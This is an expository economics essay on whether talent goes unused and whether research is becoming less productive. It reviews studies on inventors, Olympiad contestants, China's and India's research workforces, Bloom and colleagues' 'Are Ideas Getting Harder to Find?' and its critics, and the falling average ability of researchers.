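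Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if everyone invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. This is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that ability and interest are equal across all groups, though early test scores explain part of the income gap. It also counts patents, which leave out most basic science and include many minor inventions. The median inventor in the data had one patent application and one citation. The test-score results depend on only 452 inventors from a single city, most of them in their early thirties or younger when the data end. Bell and colleagues did not test any programme for introducing children to inventors, so they couldn't say how much of the gap a government could close.

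### Olympiad contestants from poorer countries

The International Mathematical Olympiad lets researchers compare talented teenagers across countries. Each country can send up to six secondary-school students, who all attempt the same six problems for a maximum of 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, using databases of mathematics doctorates and publications up to 2015.

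The scores predicted later achievement. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics, and gold medallists who took a doctorate in the subject were fifty times as likely to win it as people with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments.

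Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. The gaps were smaller for contestants from middle-income countries. The publication and citation figures are approximate, because Agarwal and Gaule read them directly from a regression on logarithms. An exact conversion would change the 34% to about 29%.

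Equal scores may not mean equal ability, because students in poorer countries may train harder for a contest that can win them a university place. They may also care less about mathematics for its own sake, and some may have done valuable work in other fields. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the medallists' current jobs and found no sign that those from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in industry, but they could not tell what medallists without an online profile were doing.

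If contestants from poorer countries had published at the same rate as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. That is a far smaller gain than a quadrupling, partly because these teenagers had already overcome most of the obstacles by being noticed, trained and sent to an international contest. The larger loss is probably among children whom nobody notices. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of contestants and 64% of gold medallists. These figures exaggerate the difference in opportunity, since every country has the same limit on contestants, whatever its population.

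*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) extended the work to Olympiads in other sciences. About 1,000 students a year win medals, and medallists go on to win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. Some of that success may come from the opportunities a medal brings. Even so, losing a few hundred such people could do real harm to research while barely changing the number of researchers. The other 90% of prizes go to people who never won a medal, so the contests also miss most of the top scientific talent.

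### Discrimination and American growth

Women and Black Americans entered skilled occupations in large numbers during the second half of the 20th century, so the United States is already using some of the talent it once left unused. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952 but could only get a job as a legal secretary.

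*The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much this change contributed to growth. It used census data on jobs and pay from 1960 to 2010 and a model in which people are better at some occupations than others and choose the one that rewards them most. Its main assumption was that the innate talents of women and Black men, relative to those of white men, did not change over the period. On that assumption, the shift in occupations must have come from less discrimination by employers, fewer barriers to education and training, or changes in what people wanted to do.

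Pay helps separate these causes. If few women became lawyers in 1960 because women disliked the work, law firms would have had to pay extra to attract them, and the pay gap between men and women would have been smaller in law than elsewhere. The data showed no such pattern, so Hsieh and colleagues attributed most of the change to falling barriers. They used age to separate barriers to education from discrimination at work. A poor education affects a generation for its whole career, whereas a change in employers' behaviour affects workers of all ages at once.

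In their main estimate, Hsieh and colleagues found that falling barriers accounted for about 41% of growth in output per person between 1960 and 2010, mostly through easier access to education and training. Part of the gain came from women moving into paid jobs from unpaid work at home, which official output leaves out. When the researchers counted work at home, the share fell to about a third. Without counting it, the share fell to about a fifth when they assumed either that people choose occupations only by preference or that one occupation's work is a poor substitute for another's.

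They also calculated that removing every remaining barrier would raise American output by only 9.9%. This is the best evidence that the United States has already used most of its spare talent, but the calculation leaves out two things that matter for research. It treats white men as free to choose any occupation, so a boy from a poor white family who never meets an inventor is counted as ending up in the right job. It also takes the growth of technology as given, so the 9.9% includes what a woman would produce through her own work as an engineer, but not the extent to which her inventions would make other people more productive.

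The two American studies also differ on whose talent goes unused. In the main model of Hsieh and colleagues, people who overcome a barrier are more talented on average than those who face none, because only the most talented find the barrier worth overcoming. Bell and colleagues found no such difference among inventors. If many people never consider research because they have never met a researcher, removing barriers alone would not bring them into the field.

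### Research in China and India

China shows how quickly a large country can increase the number of people in research. Its research and development (R&D) workforce grew from 5.24 million full-time equivalents in 2020 to 7.95 million in 2025, according to official statistics reported in Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026). That is growth of 8.7% a year, which would double the workforce about every eight years.

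These totals include technicians and support staff. The OECD (2026) found that researchers make up 42% of China's R&D workforce, compared with an average of 68% across the OECD and the European Union. Applying the 42% share to China's 2025 total gives about 3.3 million researchers. India has about 500,000, according to Vision IAS's summary of Indian government data, *Research and Development Statistics 2025-26 Report Released* (2026).

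| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (full-time equivalent) | about 3.3 million | about 0.5 million |
| Researchers per million people | about 2,400 | 354 |
| R&D spending as a share of GDP | 2.80% (2025) | 0.84% (2023–24) |

India and China have populations of similar size, so if India had as many researchers per person as China, it would have about 2.8 million more. Jones counted fewer than 10 million researchers worldwide, so this alone would increase the total by more than a quarter.

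A larger workforce doesn't guarantee proportionally more new ideas. China has led the world in highly cited papers since at least 2022, according to Ohio State University's *China surpasses US research spending*. It now also publishes more than the United States in the most selective journals. So its researchers are doing more than copying existing technology, although a country with more researchers also has more people to cite its papers.

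Comparisons of spending are less certain. The OECD (2026) estimated that China spent slightly more than the United States on R&D in 2024, after adjusting for the lower cost of goods and labour in China. Each spent over $1 trillion by that measure. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States. The adjustment uses prices from the whole economy, and nobody has a good measure of what research itself costs in each country.

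India's R&D spending has risen from 0.64% of GDP in 2020–21, and women's share of the R&D workforce rose from 18.6% to 29% over about the same period. But *Ease of Doing Research and Development in India* (2026), by the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, reports that spending is well below that of leading economies and that researchers face bottlenecks at every stage of their work. A talented student in India can therefore finish a doctorate and still lack the money or equipment to do much research.

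### Training and funding as a separate limit

The number of talented people limits research, and so does what happens to them after they choose it. In 2025 the United States raised its tax on university endowments, which may lead the richest universities to admit fewer doctoral students. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, examined how much the choice of doctoral programme matters in economics.

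Graduates of leading programmes publish more, but those programmes also choose the most promising applicants. To account for this, Angrist and colleagues compared applicants to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whom its admissions committee had ranked similarly and who had applied to similar sets of programmes. The committee's rankings predicted later success very well, and taking them into account substantially reduced the gap between programmes. Even so, graduates of the top eight programmes produced 60–75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other American programmes.

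If that difference is due to training, a student who misses a place at a top programme and goes elsewhere produces about 40% less research than they otherwise would have. The loss to economics as a whole could be smaller, because the advantage was greatest for papers in the five leading journals, where space is limited and one person's paper may displace another's. Applicants may also differ in ways that neither the committee's ranking nor their choice of programmes captures, and economics may differ from laboratory sciences.

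Funding also affects how much trained researchers can do. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to measure individual researchers' productivity without counting papers. They used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. A professor who would give up a lot of salary for a small grant presumably expects to achieve a lot with it, so the answers, combined with a model of how professors divide their time, give an estimate of productivity.

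By these estimates, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a broad field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. More productive researchers tended to have more money and time, but the match was far from perfect. Bertolotti and colleagues calculated that dividing the existing resources differently could increase scientific output by about 160%. Getting the same increase with the current division would take about 40% more funding.

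Bertolotti and colleagues give two partial explanations for the seemingly odd result that 40% more money could produce 160% more science: the mix of researchers who contribute to the total, and changes in how researchers use their time when they have more funding. They describe their results as upper bounds. The survey offered hypothetical choices and recorded what professors believed about their own productivity, so overconfident researchers could be mistaken for productive ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that the gap between what researchers have and what they should have is difficult to predict. A funding agency would therefore struggle to find the people who deserve more, and the 160% measures the gain possible with perfect information.

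### What AI tutors could change

AI tutors could give individual teaching to many children who would otherwise never have it. Randomised trials can show whether pupils learn more with an AI tutor than without one, usually over weeks or months. Tutors based on modern chatbots have existed only since about 2023, so no trial has had time to follow schoolchildren into research careers.

The New York data allow a rough estimate of what higher test scores alone might achieve. Suppose tutoring gave eight-year-olds from lower-income families the same maths scores as children from the richest fifth. If they then became inventors as often as lower-income children who already have those scores, their rate would rise from 0.52 to 0.96 per 1,000. That would nearly double the number of inventors from these families, but the children would still be only half as likely to become inventors as those from the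 richest fifth. Closing the rest of the gap would probably require contact with inventors, and a trial that measures only test scores can't show whether software could replace that contact.

### What four times as many researchers would do

We can use the idea production function to estimate how much difference unused talent could make. In the earlier example, with λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling the number of researchers once eventually raised technology by about 26%. Suppose instead that the number quadruples overnight, the increase Bell and colleagues calculated for American inventors, and then keeps growing at 3% a year.

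The growth rate of technology jumps from 1% to 4%, then drifts back to 1% as A³ also quadruples relative to its original path. Technology therefore ends up higher by a factor of

4^(1/3) = 1.59

or about 59%. After t years, the level of technology relative to the original path is

(4 − 3e^(−0.03t))^(1/3)

| Years after the increase | Growth rate of technology | Technology level, compared with no increase |
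|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | the same |
| 10 | 2.3% | 21% higher |
| 25 | 1.5% | 37% higher |
| 50 | 1.2% | 49% higher |
| 100 | 1.0% | 57% higher |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 59% higher |

Technology growing at 1% a year takes 46 years to rise by 59%, so the extra researchers eventually put the world permanently 46 years ahead of where it would have been.

The result depends on λ and β. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is only one half, technology eventually improves by 26%. If λ is 1 and β is 2, it eventually doubles. The calculation also assumes that research quadruples everywhere and that the new researchers are as good as the existing ones. With λ = 1 and β = 3, raising India to China's number of researchers per person would add about 9% to the level of technology. Reallocating funding in a way that increased the flow of new ideas by 160% worldwide would add about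 38%.

It takes decades to educate a generation, so none of this could happen quickly. Bell and colleagues calculated that, at the rate women's share of American inventors has been rising, it will take 118 years to reach equal numbers of male and female inventors. If the quadrupling took 40 years, the number of researchers would grow by about 6.5% a year instead of 3%. Technology growth would rise towards 2.2% a year over those four decades, then gradually fall back to 1%.

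## Whether research is becoming less productive

The value of extra researchers depends on β, which the worked examples so far have set at 3. Bloom and colleagues estimated a value close to this for the US economy, and their 2020 article is the main evidence that each researcher now adds less to growth. It compares how fast various technologies improved with how much research went into each. In almost every case, research grew many times over while the technology's percentage rate of improvement stayed about the same or fell.

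Their critics mostly accept that research has grown much faster than productivity. They disagree about whether this means that ideas are harder to find.

### Measuring research and its results

In most cases, Bloom and colleagues measure progress as percentage growth. They measure research input as the number of skilled people the R&D spending could have hired, which they calculate by dividing that spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If these men earn $50,000 on average, a company that spends $50 million on R&D has 1,000 "effective" researchers, even if half the money is spent on equipment.

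Skilled pay rises as a country gets richer, so the same laboratory costs more each decade without doing more research. Dividing research spending by skilled pay removes this effect. It also partly corrects for a fall in researchers' ability, because if an expanding field hires less able people at lower salaries, each counts as less than one researcher. But as more Americans went to university, the average graduate may have become less able, so graduate pay may have risen more slowly than pay for a given level of ability. Research input would then have grown by less than calculated. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations with GDP per person in place of graduate pay and got similar results.

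"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" sets λ, the exponent on research input, at 1. A lower λ makes the estimated fall in research productivity smaller, but even a λ of 0.5, which halves the growth of effective research input, leaves a clear decline.

National totals alone can't show that research has become less productive at improving any given product. A larger economy makes more products, so the total number of researchers could grow while the number working on each product stays the same. Several economists used this argument in the late 1990s to defend models with constant research productivity. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual technologies as well as the whole economy.

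### The case of computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues worked from inputs to result as follows:

1. **Output.** Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. They treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.
2. **Input.** They added up R&D spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's spending went on semiconductors. After they divided by skilled pay, research input had risen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.
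3. **Research productivity.** The same growth rate took 18 times as much research, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It halved about every ten years.
4. **β.** In the idea production function, growth stays constant only if S rises as fast as A^β. S grew by 6.8% a year and A by 35%, so β is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2.

With a β of 0.2, returns diminish slowly. The equation implies that if research input had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, when it would still have been growing by about 9% a year. The actual increase was about 3 million-fold.

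Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors because research grew quickly, and each advance made the next one slightly harder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra research worthwhile.

The 18-fold figure depends on which spending is counted. Narrower and broader definitions give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending gives 347-fold, which led the blog Nintil to ask whether some companies had become worse at research while ideas remained as easy to find. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's estimated R&D in 1971, so the rise in its spending mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company. According to a summary of Bloom and colleagues, the published article also measured output by the industry's total factor productivity from 1975 to 2011, and by that measure research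 productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues measured growth in yield per acre for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Yield per farmer would also have reflected tractors and other machinery, which seed researchers didn't produce. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seeds rose 23-fold while yield growth slowed by more than half, so research productivity fell 52-fold. Research on cotton seeds rose 11-fold, but yield growth nearly tripled, so research productivity fell only 4-fold. When the researchers also counted work on crop protection, such as pesticides, the productivity of cotton research rose instead of falling.

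Farmers might have moved onto poorer land, which would hide some of the improvement in seeds. Bloom and colleagues replied that land quality would have had to fall implausibly fast to explain the results, and that the total acreage of some crops had shrunk.

Nobody records R&D spending for each disease over a long period, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research input by counting scientific papers and, separately, papers about clinical trials. It measures output as the years of life that people gained as fewer died of the disease. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell only 1.2-fold if every paper counts as research, but 4.8-fold if only papers about trials do. Productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it started to fall, which suggests that research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

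Drug discovery shows a similar decline. Bloom and colleagues reported in a 2017 working paper that research productivity, measured by newly approved types of drug, fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. According to *Draft for comment*, a new drug is usually worth selling only if it improves on existing ones, which Jack Scannell called the "better than the Beatles" problem.

To check whether these fields were typical, Bloom and colleagues used data on publicly traded American firms since 1980. They treated growth in sales, stock market value, employment or revenue per worker as a sign of new ideas. Among 469 firms with sales data for three decades, research input rose by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, although productivity rose at 12% of the firms. This is weaker evidence than the crop data, because a firm's sales can slow for many reasons besides its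 research, such as age and competition. They later added census data on manufacturers, which let them count scientists directly instead of estimating research input by dividing spending by pay, and found that research productivity fell by 6% a year.

For the whole US economy, output was growth in total factor productivity, and input was investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, input rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of that fall came from the increase in research, while slower growth in total factor productivity accounted for a factor of less than 2. The country therefore had to double its research about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

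The table gives the main results, with estimates of β from the 2017 working paper. The crop figures include only research on seeds, and the medical figures include only clinical trials.

| | Research input rose | Research productivity fell | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Publicly traded firms, by sales, three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
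| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |

Including crop protection lowers β to 4.5 for corn, 3.8 for soybeans and 3.7 for wheat, and makes it negative for cotton. The medical cases have no β because their output is measured in years of life rather than percentage growth.

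β is only meaningful together with the measure of technology behind it, so comparing it between fields requires some care. Halving a transistor's width and length quadruples the number that fit in the same area, so density grows twice as fast in percentage terms as width shrinks. If an engineer measured progress by width instead of density, A would grow half as fast and β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, even though the history of chips would be the same. Changing the unit in this way can't explain the whole difference between 0.2 for chips and 7.2 for corn.

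### Percentage gains or absolute gains

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, objects that the results depend on an arbitrary definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. If each idea were instead defined as adding a fixed number of transistors to a chip, chip research would have become about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014. The yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times larger at the end of that period, using 18 times as much research. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment, also questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

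Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose their definition for convenience, and that they might more accurately have asked in their title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is still the right question for forecasting growth, because economists describe growth in living standards in percentages. Someone earning $100 notices an extra $10 much more than someone earning $10,000 does.

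The two chip results are also compatible, because with a β as low as 0.2, each researcher's absolute gains rise steeply as technology advances, while the percentage gains fall slowly.

Switching to absolute gains reverses the result for chips but not for most of the other cases. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields rose by roughly the same number of bushels each year. Since research on corn seeds rose 23-fold over the same period, the gain in bushels per researcher fell about 23-fold. They also show that US total factor productivity grew in a straight line from 1950 to 2014 while research increased many times over, so research productivity in the economy fell on either definition.

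For medicine, Bloom and colleagues switched from percentage growth to absolute gains because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues also object to this switch, which they call inconsistent. They argue that choosing the definition to match the historical trend fixes the output in advance, so that only the number of researchers can affect the result.

The inconsistency is real but has little effect on the numbers. American life expectancy rose by only about 7% between 1975 and 2006, so an extra year of life was almost the same percentage gain at the end of the period as at the start. The charge that the output is fixed in advance is fair for chips, where Bloom and colleagues assumed steady growth of 35% a year, but wrong for crops, where they measured yield growth and found that it had slowed for corn and sped up for cotton.

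Guzey and colleagues also suggest that each extra year of life might take many more ideas than the one before, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. They calculate that if the number of ideas needed grew about 2.7-fold with each year gained, medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006. Researchers would then be finding ideas slightly faster than before, but each extra year of life would still take more research than the last because it would need so many more ideas.

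### Problems with total factor productivity

Studying individual technologies can't show whether research as a whole is getting less productive, since people may keep opening up new fields as progress in old ones slows. Someone studying computing 100 years ago would have looked at mechanical gears or relays and missed the transistor. Nicholas Bloom told the economist Tyler Cowen that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones replace them. Bloom and colleagues try to answer that question using total factor productivity, which includes the effect of every new field.

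Guzey and colleagues argue that economists should never use total factor productivity to measure innovation. Besides technology, it reflects recessions, management and how well the economy directs its resources. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although the country's income per person had doubled.

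Measured output also misses free products. Wikipedia has far more readers than *Encyclopaedia Britannica* ever had, but it earns almost nothing from sales. When readers switched from buying *Britannica* to using Wikipedia, measured output fell even though people had better access to information.

These examples show that total factor productivity is a poor guide to innovation over a decade or in a single country. They don't explain why a 23-fold increase in research didn't speed up growth. Bloom and colleagues note that if research productivity had stayed constant, the true growth rate would have doubled every 10 to 15 years, as research did. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in *Draft for comment*, calculated that growth of 2% a year in 1930 would have become about 50% a year by now. Statisticians could easily miss a percentage point or two of growth, but they would notice an economy doubling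 every 18 months or so.

Missing a percentage point or two of annual growth would still change β a lot. Total factor productivity has grown by about 1.5% a year. If technology had grown at a steady 3% a year, with research input still growing at 4.3%, β would be about 1.4 instead of 3.4.

### Adjusting the chip figures

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the chip result was fragile. Starting from the 18-fold increase in research, they made four adjustments:

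- Counting only semiconductor research at each firm reduces the increase from 18-fold to 8-fold.
- If semiconductors now have twice as many uses, such as sensors and solar cells, only half of that research still concerns the density of transistors on chips. The increase is then 4-fold.
- If the best people have moved to software, the typical chip researcher might now produce a quarter as many ideas. After this adjustment research has not increased at all.
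- If older and more bureaucratic companies waste half their researchers' effort, useful research has halved.

By this calculation, ideas for improving chips became twice as easy to find. Guzey and colleagues call the calculation a hypothetical exercise and say they find constant research productivity implausible.

Bloom and colleagues had already made the first adjustment in their tables. The second is reasonable, but nobody has measured its size. The adjustments for ability and bureaucracy describe possible reasons for a decline in research productivity, so they are not evidence against one. The cause of a decline matters when machines do the research, because an AI system would still face harder problems but would not become less able when talented people left for software companies.

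### Patents and growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. If farmers were slow to buy better seeds, for example, yields would stagnate even though researchers were productive. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first released in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues counted patents to try to separate a shortage of ideas from other causes of slow growth. They linked US patents to data on nearly all private employers from 1977 onwards, whereas earlier studies had often covered only large manufacturers or publicly traded companies.

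| If ideas were getting harder to find | What Fort and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Firms would get fewer patents per dollar of R&D | They got more, after adjusting for inflation |
| A firm that raised its R&D would gain fewer extra patents than in the past | A 1% increase in R&D went with 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by the mid-2010s |
| Firms would patent less and less for reasons unrelated to their R&D | A clear downward trend appeared in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis |
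| New patents would add less to a firm's growth | The link between patents and sales per worker did not weaken, and was strongest in the later years |

Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, because a rising number of patents might mean only that firms patent more trivial inventions. A breakthrough patent is one whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. In the 2025 version, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, patents per dollar of R&D had increased by 50% since 1977 and breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled.

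The data also help explain why earlier studies found a decline. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, as the share from firms in information and professional services grew. When Fort and colleagues looked only at publicly traded firms, they also found that patents per dollar had fallen, which is a reason to put less weight on the firm-level results of Bloom and colleagues. But breakthrough patents per dollar rose even among publicly traded firms.

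Fort and colleagues contradict Bloom and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. Each patent adds one idea, so patents per dollar measure the absolute gain from research. If β is between 0 and 1, that gain rises as technology advances, while the percentage gain falls, as happened with transistors. Fort and colleagues also related a firm's growth to the *percentage* increase in its stock of patents, so a firm needs more and more new patents to keep growing at the same rate. Their findings are evidence against a β of 3 for the whole economy, but not against a β of 0.5, which would still mean that steady growth needs ever more research.

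Patents are also an uncertain measure of ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and patent offices can become stricter or more lenient. The 2025 version found that the average patent had become less valuable to its owner, judging by how share prices moved when the patent office granted it. Asterisk interprets this as markets failing to reward good technology, but it could also mean that the inventions were less useful.

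If ideas are as plentiful as ever, something else must have slowed growth. Asterisk cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that average productivity growth within American firms had held up while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of a related decline in business dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. Nobody has established why this happened, but possible causes include market power, regulation and poor access to finance.

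*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 paper from the US Census Bureau, offers a different explanation. It found that the returns to R&D in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and concluded that technology must also be going out of date faster. A firm may then need to do more research just to replace technology that its rivals have made obsolete.

Market problems could explain much of the slow growth of the past two decades, when growth unrelated to firms' own patents was weakest, according to Fort and colleagues. They are a less convincing explanation for the whole period since the 1930s. Research effort grew by about 4% a year for most of a century without growth speeding up. For market problems to explain that, markets would have had to deteriorate steadily throughout, including during the rapid growth after the Second World War.

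The dispute affects what a large increase in research could achieve. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding more and better researchers, including AI systems, is the way to speed up growth. If Fort and colleagues are right, many of the extra ideas may never reach the market. The think tank employs Goldschlag, who worked on the patent study.

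### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Citations are another way to measure research without using growth. When a discovery replaces earlier work, later researchers tend to cite only the discovery, but when it just refines that work, they tend to cite both. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) used this pattern to score 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1.

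Suppose ten later papers cite a given paper, the works in its reference list, or both. Six cite only the paper, two cite only the earlier works and two cite both. The score is the number that cite only the paper minus the number that cite both, divided by all ten, which gives (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

Average disruptiveness scores fell steeply. The average for papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010, and the average for patents in computing and communications fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers and patents grew enormously. This resembles the steady rate of first-rate discoveries that Rescher described.

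*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traces the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing those references, so the paper automatically gets the maximum score of 1. Such records were much more common among older papers, and Holst and colleagues found that most of these papers did contain references that the databases had failed to record. As the records improved, the average score would have fallen even if science hadn't changed. An error in the original charts hid these perfect scores, though the averages still included them.

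Park, Leahey and Funk answered their critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They removed the papers and patents without references and still found a decline. They also found a decline in the dataset the critics preferred, and pointed out that the critics' own statistical model showed a significant fall. They argued that the critics' data were poor, with nearly three times as many papers lacking references as in the original study.

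With millions of papers, even a tiny decline is statistically significant, so its size matters more than its significance. Park, Leahey and Funk argue that the remaining decline is large enough to matter, comparing it with other major changes in science. But the steep fall in the original charts is no longer reliable evidence. The constant number of highly disruptive works needs the same correction, because papers with missing references are also counted as highly disruptive.

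### Where the decline is clearest

The evidence of a steep decline in research productivity is strongest for corn, soybeans and wheat, because researchers can measure both yields and spending fairly well and find the decline whether they measure yield growth in percentages or in bushels. The evidence for breast cancer and heart disease also points to a large fall, but it relies on counting papers, which is a rough measure of research. Cotton is an exception to the decline.

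For chips, the decline in research productivity is well established but slow. Even the definitions of R&D that give 8-fold and 26-fold falls imply a β of only 0.14 to 0.22.

For the whole economy, the direction of the trend is much more certain than its size, since a plausible error in measured growth could more than halve β. Patent counts can't determine the size either, because nobody knows by what percentage a patent improves technology. Disruption scores describe how researchers cite each other and don't measure how fast technology improves.

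None of these fields can be used as a proxy for AI research. If λ is 1, the β for chips gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of cumulative research input produced about five doublings of density. The β for corn gives an r of about 0.14, so each doubling raised yields by about 10%. AI systems that took over AI research could speed up progress without more people or computers if r for AI were as high as it is for chips, but not if it were as low as it is for corn.

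## Why the average researcher may be contributing less

Research productivity may have fallen partly because the average researcher contributes less, but a β calculated from a headcount of researchers attributes the whole fall to harder problems. As research expanded, it may have taken in less able people, which economists call a selection effect. Newcomers may also have to learn more before they can add anything new, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Either effect would lower productivity even if the remaining problems were no harder than the old ones. Both also matter for AI, because AI researchers don't have to be recruited or trained one at a time.

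### Who goes to college and who enters research

Lorenz Ekerdt of the US Census Bureau and Kai-Jie Wu of Penn State built a model of how Americans become researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. The American Economic Review has accepted the study, according to its list of *Forthcoming Articles*. The model works in four steps:

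1. **Ability.** Each person has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, an ability specific to research and an ability specific to other graduate work. The mix of abilities in the population never changes.
2. **College.** People go to college if they expect the gain in pay to outweigh the cost. The gain is larger for people with more general ability, so those above some cutoff go and the rest don't.
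3. **Research.** Graduates choose between research and other graduate work, depending on what each would pay them and how much they like it.
4. **Expansion.** When research grows as a share of the workforce, it takes in people who would previously have done something else. Average ability falls if these people are less able than the existing researchers.

Research's share of the workforce can grow because more people go to college or because a larger share of graduates choose research. In the United States, all of the growth came from more people going to college. The figures below are from Ekerdt and Wu's January 2025 slides, and the last row is the product of the other two rows.

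| | 1960 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates as a share of the workforce | 10.4% | 36.9% |
| Researchers as a share of graduates | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Researchers as a share of the workforce | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Other rich countries followed the same pattern. Across 18 OECD countries, researchers doubled as a share of the population between 1980 and 2010 but fell by about a fifth as a share of graduates.

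A short calculation shows how expanding college could halve average ability. The model assumes that the logarithm of general ability follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most able share p of the population goes to college, the average graduate's ability, relative to the average for the whole population, is

Φ(σ − c) / p

where c is the cutoff for going to college, in standard deviations above the middle of the curve, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The slides give a variance of 1.335, so σ is about 1.16. In 1960, when p was 10.4%, the average graduate had 4.4 times the average ability of the population. By 2017, when p was 36.9%, the ratio had fallen to 2.2, a drop of about 51%. The average for researchers fell slightly less, by 48%, because research was taking a smaller and more select share of graduates.

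The average researcher could contribute less without anyone becoming less able. The people who would have done research in 1960 could still be doing it, alongside many others. The number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, so total research input, adjusted for ability, would still have roughly tripled.

### What researchers' pay reveals about their ability

Ekerdt and Wu couldn't observe ability directly, so they inferred it from pay. They counted people as researchers if they worked in science, engineering or a related occupation and said that research or development was their main activity. The National Survey of College Graduates has collected this information only since 1993. For earlier years, Ekerdt and Wu used census data and assumed that the share of researchers within each occupation had stayed constant. These shares barely changed between 2003 and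 2021, but nobody can check them for the 1960s.

The size of the estimated fall depends mostly on the spread of pay. If an occupation starts taking people from further down the range of ability, the gap between its best-paid and worst-paid members should widen. Researchers' pay did become more unequal after 1960, and so did the pay of other graduates. The widening happened almost entirely within occupations. The widening was similar among researchers under 35, so rewards to older researchers for past discoveries can't explain it.

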